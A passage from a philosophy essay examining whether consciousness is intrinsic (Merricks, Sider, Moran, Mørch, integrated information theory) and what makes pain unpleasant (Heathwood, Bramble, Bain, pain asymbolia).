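3. Mary and Martha-minus consist of exactly similar atoms in exactly similar arrangements.
4. Therefore, two things can match atom for atom and yet differ in an intrinsic property.

Merricks concludes that the intrinsic properties of a whole don't always supervene on its atoms and the relations between them. He also assumes, as many philosophers do, that any object could have a duplicate in a world containing nothing else. It follows that two entire worlds could match atom for atom although only one contained a conscious being.

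To support the first premise, Merricks says that being conscious has the "mark" of an intrinsic property, since something could be conscious even if nothing else existed. Most theists think God might never have created anything, and someone who believes that she alone exists is wrong but doesn't contradict herself. Merricks accepts that this mark isn't infallible, since being alone in the universe also has it but isn't intrinsic. But he thinks the exceptions are properties that require other things not to exist, or that concern the past or the future, and that being conscious does neither.

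Denying that Martha-minus exists avoids the puzzle but doesn't save the supervenience of wholes on atoms. If Mary's atoms make up an object and Martha-minus's atoms don't, then matching atoms can still differ in what they make up. Moran adds in *Living without microphysical supervenience* that it would be arbitrary to reject Martha-minus but accept more familiar parts of people, such as heads and hands.

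Hawley (1998) replies in *Merricks on Whether Being Conscious is Intrinsic* that the example gives a reason to reject the first premise. Mary's atoms seem to form a conscious being because they are suitably isolated, with no further finger joined to them. A creature alone in the universe would be isolated too, so the fact that it could be conscious doesn't show that being conscious is intrinsic.

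Merricks had anticipated the suggestion that being conscious is extrinsic. He thought that people who want consciousness to depend on physical facts want it to depend on relevant ones, and should be dismayed if it could depend on a single atom in a finger. Hawley isn't dismayed by this. On Hawley's view, if you grew an extra toe, you would still be conscious, because you would just be bigger. All of you except the toe would then be an object just like you as you are now, but it wouldn't be you and it wouldn't be conscious.

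In *On Whether Being Conscious is Intrinsic*, Merricks (1998) replies that he never claimed that an extra toe would make anyone unconscious. He claimed that an atom in a finger makes the difference between a conscious thing and one that is not, which remains odd whoever those things are. Hawley also finds it mysterious that consciousness, if it is intrinsic, should be absent whenever the finger is present. Merricks agrees, but thinks it is just as mysterious if consciousness is extrinsic.

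This last claim seems wrong. Someone stops being the tallest person in the room when a taller person arrives, and this isn't mysterious, because being the tallest partly consists in there being nobody taller. If being conscious partly consisted in not belonging to a larger conscious thing, we could explain in the same way why something stops being conscious when it becomes part of one. But it is hard to see why consciousness should be like that.

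### Rocks inside boulders

Sider thinks that being conscious depends on what a thing is part of, because most of our words for things stand for maximal properties. Most of a house isn't a second house, though it would have been a house if nobody had built the rest. A boulder contains many parts that match smaller rocks atom for atom, but we don't say that it contains thousands of rocks. If being a rock were intrinsic, we could use Merricks's reasoning to conclude that whether something is a rock doesn't supervene on its atoms. Nobody would accept that, so Sider infers that being a rock is extrinsic.

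Dretske used being a rock, as opposed to being a crock, as his example of what a thing is apart from its relations. If Sider is right, being a rock is extrinsic too, though it depends on what a thing adjoins and not on who sees it. Dretske's contrast survives, since shutting your eyes doesn't join a rock to anything. But it seems a property can be extrinsic without anyone suspecting it until someone thinks of an unusual enough case.

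Sider gives three arguments that being conscious is also extrinsic. The first uses Lewis's definition of duplicates. Mary and Martha-minus match in all their fundamental physical properties and relations, so they are duplicates unless there are fundamental properties that aren't physical. If they are duplicates, being conscious is extrinsic, since only one of them is conscious.

He then asks how we know that Martha-minus isn't conscious. She has Martha's working brain, and she "laughs" and "speaks" whenever Martha does. So we can't have learned it in the usual way, by examining behaviour and anatomy. Sider thinks we know it from our concept of consciousness, which applies only to the largest suitable thing in the area.

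Finally, he imagines leaving Martha-minus as she is and removing the rest of the universe, including the finger. What remained would have a working brain and wouldn't be part of anything larger, so presumably it would be conscious. But it would have the same intrinsic properties as Martha-minus has now.

All three arguments assume that Martha-minus isn't conscious. Someone who thinks consciousness is a fundamental, non-physical property of whole people can reject the first and third arguments. Sider accepts this. He wants to show only that the example gives people who don't already hold such a view no reason to adopt it.

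He agrees with Merricks that one atom couldn't make the difference between a person's experiences and those of a doorknob. To explain why his view doesn't imply this, he introduces a property called consciousness*, which a thing has if it meets all the intrinsic requirements for consciousness. Mary and Martha-minus are both conscious*. Martha-minus isn't conscious only because she is part of a slightly larger conscious* thing. He thinks our word "conscious" excludes such parts because it is convenient to count people and to refer to one at a time.

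Merricks (2003) replies to Sider in *Maximality and Consciousness*. He first points out that a property can be maximal, on the rough definition, without being extrinsic. If your mass is exactly 60 kg, no large part of you has that mass, yet having it is intrinsic. Sider needs the stronger claim that large parts of conscious things fail to be conscious because they are parts of something larger.

Merricks's main objection is that Sider has changed only the words. It was incredible that thousands of beings in Martha's chair should all have experiences, and it is no less incredible if we call all but one of them "conscious*". He also notes that on Sider's view you can't tell by introspection that you are conscious, since you would feel exactly the same if you were merely conscious*. Rocks are different, Merricks says, because it does no harm to admit that a boulder contains thousands of them,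 whereas thousands of sufferers in one chair would raise serious moral questions. (He doesn't believe in rocks anyway, only in atoms in a rock-like arrangement.)

Sider replies in advance that these beings wouldn't displace one another. They share a brain and nearly all their other parts, and they "think" the same thoughts, which makes them less alarming than thousands of separate minds would be. But Merricks is right that, on Sider's view, each of them has whatever experiences Martha has.

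This greatly limits what Sider has shown about pain. If Martha has a toothache, then Martha-minus has a toothache*, and it hurts* in just the same way. Joining a finger to Mary's hand would change which object we should call conscious, but it wouldn't make any hurting start or stop. So even if being conscious is extrinsic in Sider's sense, the part that matters to someone with a toothache could still be intrinsic.

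### A difference in kind

Moran accepts Merricks's argument but wants to explain why Mary and Martha-minus differ. To do so, he distinguishes supervenience from grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever makes it the case. On his view, Mary's consciousness is grounded in what her atoms are like and how they are arranged, even if another thing with matching atoms isn't conscious.

Moran thinks an arrangement of atoms can make Mary conscious without doing the same for everything that has it, because grounds can have conditions. For example, a signature may make a contract binding only on condition that the signer is an adult, although it is the signature that binds her, not her age. In Moran's account, the condition is the kind of thing something is. Mary's atoms can make her conscious because she is a person, but the same arrangement doesn't make Martha-minus conscious, because Martha-minus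 is only part of a person.

Moran therefore thinks consciousness can be intrinsic even though having it depends on extrinsic factors. Something entirely within Mary makes her conscious, and her surroundings merely allow it to do so.

Sider objected that Mary and Martha-minus still appear to be duplicates, and duplicates share all their intrinsic properties. In reply, Moran questions whether intrinsic properties have to obey this rule. He also suggests that consciousness might itself be a perfectly natural property, in which case Mary and Martha-minus wouldn't be duplicates.

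The second reply fits awkwardly with the rest of Moran's view, because philosophers usually take perfectly natural properties to be the ones that nothing else explains, and he wants atoms to explain consciousness. The first reply lets him call consciousness intrinsic, but only by giving up Lewis's test. If two things that are otherwise exactly alike can differ in consciousness because only one is part of a person, then whether a thing is conscious still depends on what lies outside it, although Moran's account makes that dependence easier to understand.

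### Too many workspaces

Someone might say that Merricks's puzzle arises only because he treats a whole body as conscious. If consciousness belongs to a certain part of the brain, fingers don't matter. But Mørch shows that the same problem occurs within the brain. She argues that, on almost any plausible theory of consciousness, these three claims can't all be true:

- Intrinsicality: consciousness is intrinsic.
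- Non-overlap: conscious systems don't overlap with other conscious systems.
- Reductionism: more fundamental properties constitute consciousness.

Suppose, for example, that to be conscious is to be a global workspace. The network that does the broadcasting in the woman's brain may contain billions of neurons. All of this network except one neuron also broadcasts, so it too is a global workspace and, by the theory, conscious. The same is true whichever neuron we leave out, so there must be billions of overlapping conscious systems in her head.

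A workspace theorist could avoid this by saying that only the largest workspace is conscious. But a network is the largest only if it isn't connected to further neurons that would form a larger workspace with it. An exact duplicate of the network might have such connections, and then it wouldn't be conscious. The theorist would therefore keep reductionism and non-overlap but give up intrinsicality. Choosing the workspace that broadcasts most widely doesn't help, since that also requires a comparison with larger networks. Mørch argues that the same problem affects Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's theory, which links consciousness to coordinated quantum events inside neurons, because adding or removing one event would usually leave another coordinated set.

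She thinks there are two ways to avoid this problem. We could say that a workspace is conscious only if it doesn't contain a smaller one. Whether a network contains a smaller workspace depends only on its own parts, so this property is intrinsic. Or we could say that a conscious workspace must have some exact size, which is intrinsic for the same reason that having an exact mass is.

Both proposals have implausible consequences. A child's consciousness comes to include more information and more varied experiences as her brain develops. But if only the smallest workspace were conscious, this development would usually just add neurons around it and leave her consciousness unchanged. Requiring an exact size is also implausible, because brains differ between people and one person's brain is in different states at different times.

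These proposals probably also fail to prevent overlap. Suppose that any 100 of a certain 101 neurons would make a workspace, but 99 wouldn't. Then there would be 101 smallest workspaces, each with 100 neurons. None would contain another, but any two would share 99 neurons. So Mørch seems to concede too much when she says that smallest and exact-size systems don't overlap.

The requirement that a conscious system be the largest one has a similar weakness. Peter Unger pointed out that a cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets qualify equally well as the largest cloud in a given part of the sky. The largest global workspace may be just as hard to identify, because "global" and "workspace" are vague. To pick out exactly one conscious system, a theory would need to define consciousness by a quantity with a precise value.

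### Integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi originated, does this with a quantity called integrated information, written Φ and pronounced "phi". Roughly, Φ measures how much a system's present state limits its own possible past and future states, and how much those limits depend on connections between its parts.

Two lamps can be connected so that every second, each copies the state the other was in a second earlier. If the left lamp is now on and the right lamp is off, then a second ago the left was off and the right was on, and in a second they will have swapped again. To see how much of this depends on the connections, we imagine cutting them so that neither lamp responds to the other. We can then infer nothing from one lamp's state about the other's past or future. Because the cut makes a difference, the pair has some Φ. If each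 lamp copied only its own previous state, the cut would make no difference, and the pair would have no Φ.

Calculating Φ for a larger system involves comparing the whole with versions of it that have been cut in various ways. A system has high Φ if even the least damaging cut would greatly change what its present state implies about its past and future.

Nearly everything has some Φ, including, according to Mørch, atoms, protons, social groups and the solar system. If any amount were enough for consciousness, the woman's brain would overlap with vast numbers of conscious systems, some larger and some smaller. IIT rules this out with its exclusion postulate, under which a system is conscious only if it has more Φ than every other system that overlaps it. So a neuron in the active part of the woman's brain isn't conscious on its own, because it belongs to a system with more Φ. The crowd in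 the street outside isn't conscious either, because its members have more Φ than it does.

Φ itself may be precise, but whether something has the most Φ depends on other things, just as being the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there. David Chalmers briefly noted that exclusion therefore seems to make consciousness extrinsic, and Mørch develops the objection with two examples.

The first concerns the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Some researchers think that when surgeons cut it, the patient comes to have two streams of consciousness, one in each hemisphere. IIT can explain this. Suppose each hemisphere has a Φ of 6 and the two together have a Φ of 10. Then the larger system is conscious, and neither hemisphere is conscious by itself. As the surgeon cuts more fibres, the combined value falls. Once it is below 6, each hemisphere has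 more Φ than the system they form together, and there are two conscious systems instead of one. If the fibres healed, the two systems would merge again.

A real operation also changes what happens inside each hemisphere, because signals stop arriving from the other side. But suppose the combined value drops below 6 when the surgeon cuts one particular fibre that happens not to be carrying a signal. Nothing in the left hemisphere has to change at that moment, yet the hemisphere goes from being part of something conscious to being conscious itself. Maudlin would find this as strange as Olympia's toothache depending on a slack chain.

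### A grid of brains

Mørch's second example concerns events much farther away. A grid is a system in which each element has the same connections to a few neighbours. According to IIT, the Φ of a suitably connected grid rises in proportion to the number of its elements, and a grid can have any number of elements.

Suppose the elements are brains, including the woman's. With ten brains, the grid has far less Φ than any of its members, so she is conscious and the grid is not. Engineers then add more brains at the edges. Her connections to her neighbours and the Φ of her brain stay the same, but the Φ of the grid slowly grows. If each new brain adds one trillionth of the Φ that a single brain has, the grid's Φ will exceed her brain's when the grid has just over a trillion members. When the engineers connect that last brain, perhaps many light years away, every brain in the grid immediately stops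 being conscious in its own right. If the woman had a toothache, she no longer feels it, even though no signal has reached her and she is still groaning.

This dependence goes much deeper than Sider's. On his view, Martha-minus doesn't count as conscious because there is a slightly larger thing with the same thoughts, but she is still conscious*. Merricks notes that Sider doesn't mean to rule out a giant being made of billions of conscious people, as we are made of cells. But on IIT, the people in the grid lose their own experiences and points of view altogether.

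Tononi told Mørch that if the connections in a grid contain any noise, or randomness, adding elements beyond some point no longer raises its Φ. Real connections always contain some noise, so a grid of brains might never have a higher Φ than the brains in it. This doesn't make consciousness intrinsic, because an intrinsic property must be shared by all possible duplicates, not just actual ones, and a grid without noise seems possible. Mørch adds that a noisy grid might still have a higher Φ than conscious elements simpler than brains.

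IIT counts an element as part of a system if removing it without replacing it would make a difference. This is true of the brains, so IIT counts them as parts of the grid, even though one could object that something else could take their place and do the same job.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to IIT because it implies that simple, repetitive structures could be highly conscious. Tononi accepts this implication, partly because he thinks our own consciousness depends on a grid-like area at the back of the cortex. Aaronson's objection is separate from Mørch's, since someone could accept that grids can be conscious and still deny that a grid's members could lose consciousness just because the grid grew.

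Mørch suspects that we are confusing constitutive dependence with causation when it seems worse for consciousness to depend on something light years away than on something just across its border. We find it hard to believe that one thing could affect another instantly from a great distance. But nobody finds it odd that, in a very large room, you can stop being the tallest person as soon as someone taller enters at the far end. If so, the split brain is as much of a problem for intrinsicality as the grid is, although the problem is easier to notice in the grid.

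### Existing for oneself

It may seem strange that IIT faces this objection, since its supporters so strongly emphasize the word "intrinsic". They start from axioms, claims about experience that they think are self-evident, and derive a requirement on physical systems from each one. The first axiom is that experience exists intrinsically, meaning that your experience exists for you and doesn't need an outside observer. The corresponding requirement is that a conscious system must have causes and effects within itself, as the two lamps do.

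Mørch points out that this isn't what philosophers normally mean by "intrinsic". A property can depend both on a thing's relation to itself and on other things. Someone is the only self-taught pianist in a room partly because she taught herself, but she would stop being the only one if another came in. In the same way, a system could exist for itself and still be conscious only because it isn't part of anything with more Φ. The axiom therefore implies that consciousness isn't purely a matter of how a system relates to other things, but not that duplicates must be alike in whether they are conscious.

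So this axiom is consistent with exclusion, but IIT's supporters can't cite the axiom as evidence that the theory makes consciousness intrinsic in the usual sense.

A 2021 version of this objection holds that IIT must either allow conscious systems to overlap or admit that consciousness isn't intrinsic. A 2024 version starts from IIT's current claim that only what exists for itself truly exists. On this view, a crowd exists only from the point of view of someone looking at it. But whether the woman's brain truly exists depends on whether the grid around it has more Φ. While the grid has less, it doesn't truly exist, yet her existence still seems to depend on how much Φ it has.

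A supporter of IIT could say that comparing systems is only our way of finding out which ones truly exist, just as we might find the tallest person by lining everyone up. But lining people up doesn't make anyone the tallest, whereas under the exclusion postulate a system is conscious only if it has more Φ than every system it overlaps with. Perhaps the overlapping systems are only different ways of dividing up the same neurons, and it is the neurons that exist. The supporter would then have to explain how they exist, since a neuron in a conscious brain doesn't have maximal Φ either. The objection concerns a central part of the theory, which Tononi and Boly (2025) describe in the subtitle of *Integrated Information Theory* as a "consciousness-first approach to what exists".

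### What else could go

A supporter of IIT who wants consciousness to be intrinsic could give up exclusion and accept that conscious systems overlap. The woman would then be conscious whatever the size of the grid, but so would each of her hemispheres, the grid itself, and the solar system. Mørch thinks this is less of an added problem than it appears, because IIT already implies that an isolated atom could have a little consciousness, and someone who can believe that shouldn't find it much harder to believe that such systems overlap. But the theory would need a new account of dreamless sleep. A sleeping brain still has some Φ, so without exclusion it should be conscious. Supporters could reply that it is only dimly conscious and that we don't remember the experience, but it isn't clear why we would forget it.

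Dropping exclusion wouldn't be enough anyway, because Φ itself is extrinsic. To work out a system's possible pasts and futures, we have to hold its surroundings fixed, and different surroundings can give different answers. Suppose both our lamps are on, and a switch outside the system can keep the left lamp on whatever the right lamp does. While the switch is off, each lamp depends on the other. If someone turns it on, both lamps stay lit, as they would have anyway. But the left lamp no longer depends on the right one, so cutting that connection would make no difference, and the pair loses its Φ. The lamps' states haven't changed, only what would have happened if they had been different. The device in the room next to the woman's raised the same problem for functionalists. Mørch thinks other theories may avoid it, since it isn't obvious that being a global workspace depends on background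 conditions in this way.

Accepting that consciousness is extrinsic doesn't quite prevent overlap either. Jonathan Simon notes that two overlapping systems could tie for the highest Φ in the area. IIT could add a rule for ties, for instance that neither system is conscious and the one with the next highest value is conscious instead. But such a rule seems arbitrary, and a tie between two large systems could then leave only much smaller ones conscious. Alternatively, IIT could allow overlap in these cases, which would be rare and would involve few minds. That is a reasonable reply to someone who objects to thousands of conscious beings in one chair, but not to someone who thinks overlap is impossible.

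The remaining option is to reject reductionism and say that maximal Φ causes consciousness but isn't identical to it. An intrinsic property can have an extrinsic cause, as the shape of a stretched rubber band does. So the woman's toothache could be intrinsic to her even if she has it only because her brain has more Φ than anything overlapping it. But if consciousness is a separate, non-physical effect of the brain, we face the earlier worry that it has no effects, in which case her toothache doesn't make her hold her jaw.

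Mørch's own suggestion for IIT is the fusion view, a version of Russellian monism that William Seager has also defended. On this view, the particles in the woman's brain each had a very simple form of experience, or something close to it, before they came together. When the system they formed reached maximal Φ, these experiences fused into a single consciousness and stopped existing separately. Since the simple experiences were what matter is in itself, the new one takes over their role in producing her behaviour. Her consciousness is then intrinsic, doesn't overlap with any other, and has effects.

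The fusion view requires a new fundamental law, which physicists could never detect, because the particles would move the same way before and after fusion. It also requires some form of experience, or something close to it, in all matter. Mørch thinks this is easier to reconcile with IIT than with its rivals, because under IIT there is already Φ at nearly every level of nature, so one simple law could cover atoms, cells and brains.

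But the grid is harder to accept if maximal Φ causes consciousness than if it constitutes it. If maximal Φ constituted consciousness, connecting the last brain could end the woman's toothache without really changing her, just as a tall stranger can stop someone from being the tallest person in the room by walking in. If maximal Φ causes consciousness, connecting that brain has to really change her, instantly and from light years away. Mørch admits in a note that her defence of remote constitutive dependence may not extend to remote causes. The fusion view keeps consciousness intrinsic, because a woman whose experience has just fused with a trillion others is no longer a duplicate of the woman she was a moment before. But it still allows an event light years away to end her consciousness, and many people wanted consciousness to be intrinsic because they couldn't believe that was possible.

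## What makes a pain bad: its quality or the attitude taken to it

Perhaps the woman with the toothache could go on feeling exactly the same throbbing and no longer mind it, though we have assumed that she suffers for as long as she feels it. Dretske allows that a pain may not bother the person who has it. If so, a toothache is bad because of its unpleasantness, the aspect that makes it hurtful or makes us dislike it, and not because of its location, intensity or throbbing quality.

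Sensations other than pain can be unpleasant too. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, imagines a torturer called Tina who carefully avoids causing anything that strictly counts as pain. She makes her victims wear itchy wool and won't let them scratch, feeds them rotten food that makes them terribly nauseated, and holds their heads under water. Avoiding pain in the strict sense obviously doesn't excuse her. So when we say that it is wrong to cause needless pain, we seem to mean needless unpleasantness.

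### Feelings and attitudes

Bramble (2011), in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, holds that an experience is unpleasant if and only if it contains a distinctive kind of feeling. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic value*, defends the more general claim that unpleasantness is intrinsic to experiences. Derek Parfit and Heathwood instead explain unpleasantness by the subject's attitude. Parfit thought that all pains, in the morally relevant sense of the word, are unwanted while we have them, and that a pain is worse the more we want to be without it.

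Heathwood's version of this view is that a sensation is unpleasant at a given time if and only if, at that time, the person who has it wants that very sensation not to be occurring, and wants this for its own sake.

The phrase "for its own sake" excludes cases where we want a sensation, or want it to stop, for some further reason. If you clean a cut with alcohol, you may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but that doesn't make the sting pleasant. Similarly, a pleasant sensation is still pleasant if you want it to stop only because it distracts you. The desire must also be about the particular sensation you are having. Heathwood describes someone who loved a sugary cereal as a child and longs to taste it again, but finds it far too sweet. He wanted a taste of that kind, but he doesn't want the particular taste he is now experiencing.

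On this view, the woman's sensation is unpleasant because she wants it to stop, just as a rock is a crock because you see it. Without that desire, she could have exactly the same sensation, but it would not be unpleasant. Heathwood therefore says that the theory appeals to an extrinsic feature of the sensation. Even without the desire, the sensation would differ from protopain because she would still feel it. And since the desire is also hers, the unpleasantness of her toothache could still be intrinsic to her.

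### What unpleasant experiences have in common

The main argument for the attitudinal view is that unpleasant experiences vary so much. Christine Korsgaard, whom Rachels quotes, asks why we count sensations as different as a migraine, a pinprick and a bout of nausea as pains. They don't seem to share any feeling, and they don't need to share one if they are unpleasant because we want them to stop.

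The attitudinal view also explains why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites. Wanting something to be so is the opposite of wanting it not to be so, but it is hard to see how one feeling could be the opposite of another. Heathwood points out that middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo, for example, are not opposites.

Some philosophers reply that unpleasant experiences do feel alike, but in a less obvious way. Aaron Smuts says that pleasant experiences feel good and mentions their "warm glow", a description Bramble doesn't find very informative. Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to volume. A symphony, falling rain and a chirping bird sound very different, but we can still rank them by loudness. Moen develops a similar idea in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, where pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary.

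Bramble objects to comparing pleasantness to the volume of a tune. If you turn the volume down to nothing, you no longer hear the tune, but if you get bored while sitting in a park, the pleasantness can disappear while the experience of sitting there remains. This may show only that volume is the wrong comparison. Soup can be more or less salty, and soup with no salt is still soup. But saltiness has a taste of its own, so this comparison suggests that unpleasantness is a distinctive feeling after all.

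That is Bramble's own view. He thinks the unpleasant feeling usually occurs in tiny amounts scattered throughout an experience, so we can hardly pick it out. He adds that people are often bad at introspection. Eric Schwitzgebel, for example, describes honestly trying to find out whether he is angry about washing the dishes and then denying it, although his wife can see the anger in his face.

This reply works better for mild discomfort than for agony. A severe migraine and severe nausea should both contain a lot of the unpleasant feeling, so we should notice something they share. We may notice that both are awful, but it is unclear whether this means noticing a common feeling or only that we badly want both to stop.

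Rachels agrees with Korsgaard that nausea and migraine share no distinctive feeling. He suggests that an experience counts as unpleasant if it is bad because of how it feels. Unpleasantness could then be intrinsic without being a single feeling. The disadvantage is that calling these experiences unpleasant would no longer explain why they are bad, since it would only repeat that they are.

A related problem for the attitudinal view is whether wanting a toothache to stop feels like anything. Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, argue that either answer causes trouble. If the attitude has a feeling, then unpleasant experiences may share a feeling after all, and attitudinal theorists lose their main objection to the rival view. If it doesn't, it seems that two people could feel exactly alike even though one was enjoying herself and the other was suffering, which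 is very hard to believe.

### Disliking a pain because of how it feels

When you twist your ankle, Rachels says, the experience itself seems to hurt. Even Heathwood, in a passage Bramble quotes, admits it can seem incredible that stepping on a tack is painful only because of our attitude to the feeling. We naturally think that we want a pain to stop because it is unpleasant. But if its unpleasantness is just our wanting it to stop, then we seem to want it to stop because we want it to stop.

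Heathwood replies that the natural thought can be understood in a harmless way. Suppose the woman goes to the dentist to avoid unpleasant sensations next week. On his theory, she goes because she expects to have sensations that she will then want to be without, which is not circular. While her tooth is aching, however, he has to say that the ache is unpleasant because she wants it to stop, not the other way round. He accepts this as a drawback of the theory but thinks it is a small one. It is easy to believe, for instance, that the taste of a peach would not have been pleasant to Zoe if she hadn't wanted to be tasting it, but harder to believe that a burn would not have been unpleasant if she hadn't wanted to be without it.

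An attitudinal theorist can keep much of the natural thought that the woman dislikes her toothache because of how it feels, as long as "how it feels" refers to its throbbing or sharpness and not to its unpleasantness. But Rachels asks why adding dislike to an otherwise neutral sensation should produce something awful. Disliking the colour of your neighbour's curtains, for example, doesn't make looking at them awful.

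The felt-quality view also leaves unexplained why we all avoid unpleasantness. J. N. Findlay argued that if unpleasantness were a quality like loudness, it would be an accident that we all avoid it, and there could be creatures who didn't mind agony. Irwin Goldstein answers that we avoid pain because we recognise that it is bad. That may be true of adults, but a chicken presumably avoids pain without judging it to be bad. Hall (1989), who defends the attitudinal view, suggests that we came to dislike pain sensations through learning or evolution, because they accompany damage to the body. A defender of the felt-quality view could reply that evolution made the sensations unpleasant and that we dislike them for that reason.

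Bramble's main objection to the attitudinal view is that we can suffer without being aware of it. He uses Daniel Haybron's example of a refrigerator that whines for so long that you stop noticing it. When it goes quiet, you realise how obnoxious the noise was and that you have a headache. If the noise was unpleasant all along, its unpleasantness can't have consisted in your wanting the experience to stop, because you can't have such an attitude to an experience you are entirely unaware of.

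But perhaps the headache was unpleasant and the noise was not, or perhaps the silence is pleasant only by contrast. Higher-order theorists can add that an experience you are entirely unaware of isn't conscious, so it can't be unpleasant in the way a toothache is. The example is a serious problem only for those who already believe we can feel things without being aware of feeling them.

Other examples are just as inconclusive. Rachels imagines that someone blindfolds you and tells you to expect a hot poker, but then touches your back with ice. You cry out until you feel the ice melting. Rachels thinks you greatly disliked an experience that wasn't intensely unpleasant. An attitudinal theorist can reply that it was intensely unpleasant for a moment, despite its harmless cause.

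### Commands and evaluations

In *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?* (2012), Bain offers a third answer, partly because he thinks the attitudinal view can't explain why we have a reason to avoid pain. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to switch on any radio that is off. The disposition would let us predict what the man will do, but it wouldn't explain why doing it seemed worthwhile, and it doesn't give him a good reason to do it. If the woman's desire to be rid of her toothache were just a disposition of this kind, it wouldn't explain why the toothache is bad for her.

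Perhaps her desire is instead an impression that it would be bad for the toothache to continue. But on the attitudinal view, the toothache would then be bad because it seemed bad, so the impression could never be wrong. Bain thinks that anything that can represent how things are must also be able to misrepresent them.

Imperativists, of whom Colin Klein is one of the main defenders, explain unpleasantness by commands. On their view, the woman's toothache might be, or include, a command to stop chewing on that side. Bain objects that a painkiller stops such a command without obeying it, and that imperativists can't say why stopping it would be worth doing. They might answer that we should heed these commands because they protect our bodies. But suppose an evil genius altered your brain so that injuries no longer hurt and your lover's gentlest touch was agonising. You would have an excellent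 reason to avoid being touched, even if you knew it did you no harm.

In his blog post *Imperativism*, Klein says that pain matters to us because we care deeply about our bodies. He remembers an injection that left him not caring much about anything, including the surgery he was about to have. Concern for the body may explain why pain usually matters, but the reason to avoid the harmless touch doesn't seem to come from that concern.

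Bain's own theory, evaluativism, is that an unpleasant pain represents a disturbance in the body as bad for the person. The woman's toothache is unpleasant because she experiences the condition of her tooth as bad for her. This experience could be mistaken, as it would be with the harmless touch, so Bain avoids the problem he raised for the attitudinal view. The experience he describes is directed at the tooth, while the attitude in Heathwood's theory is directed at the experience.

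We may still wonder why an experience that represents something bad should itself be bad. An X-ray can show that a tooth is decaying without being unpleasant itself. Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, accepts that the unpleasantness of pain is bad apart from its effects and argues that evaluativism can allow for this. He can say that an X-ray isn't an experience, but it is not obvious why representing damage in an experience should make such a difference.

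Evaluativists agree with Bramble that unpleasantness is part of the experience, not a further attitude to it. But whether it is intrinsic depends on how an experience comes to represent something as bad. Brian Cutter and Tye explain this by what the experience tracks. On a historical theory like Dretske's, the woman's minute-old duplicate wouldn't represent her tooth as bad. Attitudinal theorists face the same question, because a desire is also about something. They can say that unpleasantness is intrinsic to the person only if her desires don't depend on her surroundings or her past.

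### Pain that people do not mind

People with pain asymbolia, a very rare condition caused by brain damage, seem to have the sensory quality of pain without its unpleasantness. In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman with the condition who hardly reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. She could tell sharp stimuli from dull ones anywhere on her body, but according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, she couldn't recognise what was unpleasant about a painful one. Schilder recorded eleven cases between 1928 and 1930, and researchers have reported only about 30 in total.

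In 1988 Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, all of whom had had strokes. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, their basic senses were intact and they could identify stimuli as painful, but they didn't pull away from painful stimuli on any part of the body, and their emotional reactions were absent or inappropriate. They didn't react to threatening gestures either, and five of the six didn't react to verbal threats.

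It is less clear which damage causes the condition. All six patients had damage to the insula, a part of the cortex hidden in a fold at the side of the brain. But *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the damage often extended into neighbouring areas, and that nobody has replicated the finding. The patient it describes had extensive damage on both sides of the brain to the insula and two other areas associated with emotion, but was still emotionally aware of pain.

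Nikola Grahek thought that patients with pain asymbolia feel severe pain that isn't unpleasant. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. This explains why they also ignore threats, which don't hurt. But it might mean that their pain is still unpleasant and they merely don't care. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn’t Painful* raises this possibility after pointing out that these patients, unlike lobotomised ones, don't withdraw from pinches, and that they say their pain doesn't bother them. Bain combines Grahek's idea with Klein's, suggesting that people who don't care about their bodies may be unable to experience damage as bad for them, so their pain isn't unpleasant.

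In *Pain asymbolia is not pain*, Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind deny that patients with pain asymbolia are in pain. Duval and Klein (2025) reply in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain* that the reasons for this view are relatively weak, but they think the dispute can't end until we decide how to classify asymbolia as a neurological condition. The disagreement is about what the patients feel as well as the word "pain". The patients can tell a sharp object from a blunt one, but this doesn't show that the sensory quality of pain remains, because someone can do it without feeling anything like an ordinary pain.

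Some patients who take morphine say that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Parfit took such reports to suggest that the badness of a pain consists in our disliking it. Rachels replies that the sensation may have changed without the patients noticing, especially since they are on a powerful drug. His own father said that Demerol, a similar drug, turned a sharp pain into something duller that didn't hurt. Klein and Duval also consider morphine a tricky case, because strong opiates tend to make introspection less accurate. And Bain mentions evidence that some of these patients do want their pain to stop, and are unbothered only in the sense that it no longer makes them anxious.

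Pierre Rainville and colleagues tried to separate unpleasantness from intensity under more controlled conditions. In an experiment published in 1997, they hypnotised volunteers with one hand immersed in painfully hot water, at about 47°C, and suggested that the sensation was becoming either more or less unpleasant. Ratings of unpleasantness rose and fell accordingly, while ratings of intensity stayed much the same. Brain scans showed a matching change in the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner surface of each hemisphere, but not in the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the skin.

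The volunteers might have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted, but the scans make this less likely to be the whole explanation. A recent review, *Pain Perception and Modulation*, also reports that damage to the anterior cingulate cortex reduces the emotional side of pain without impairing the ability to tell where a stimulus is and how strong it is. Together with the hypnosis experiment, this is good evidence that unpleasantness and sensory quality are distinct.

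But the hypnosis experiment doesn't show what unpleasantness is. Heathwood can say that the volunteers wanted more or less strongly for the same sensation to stop. Bramble can say that they had more or less of the unpleasant feeling, and Bain that they experienced the heat as worse or less bad for them. The activity in the anterior cingulate cortex could be the basis of any of these. Changing a note's volume without changing its pitch shows that the two are different, but not that volume is an attitude of the listener.

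To decide between the views, we would need to find someone who had the unpleasant feeling and didn't mind it. Bramble would say that this person was suffering, and Heathwood would say that she wasn't. But we would have to rely on what she told us. If she said that her pain didn't bother her, Bramble could explain this by saying that the unpleasant feeling had gone, and Heathwood could explain it by saying that the desire had gone.

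### Bad for its own sake

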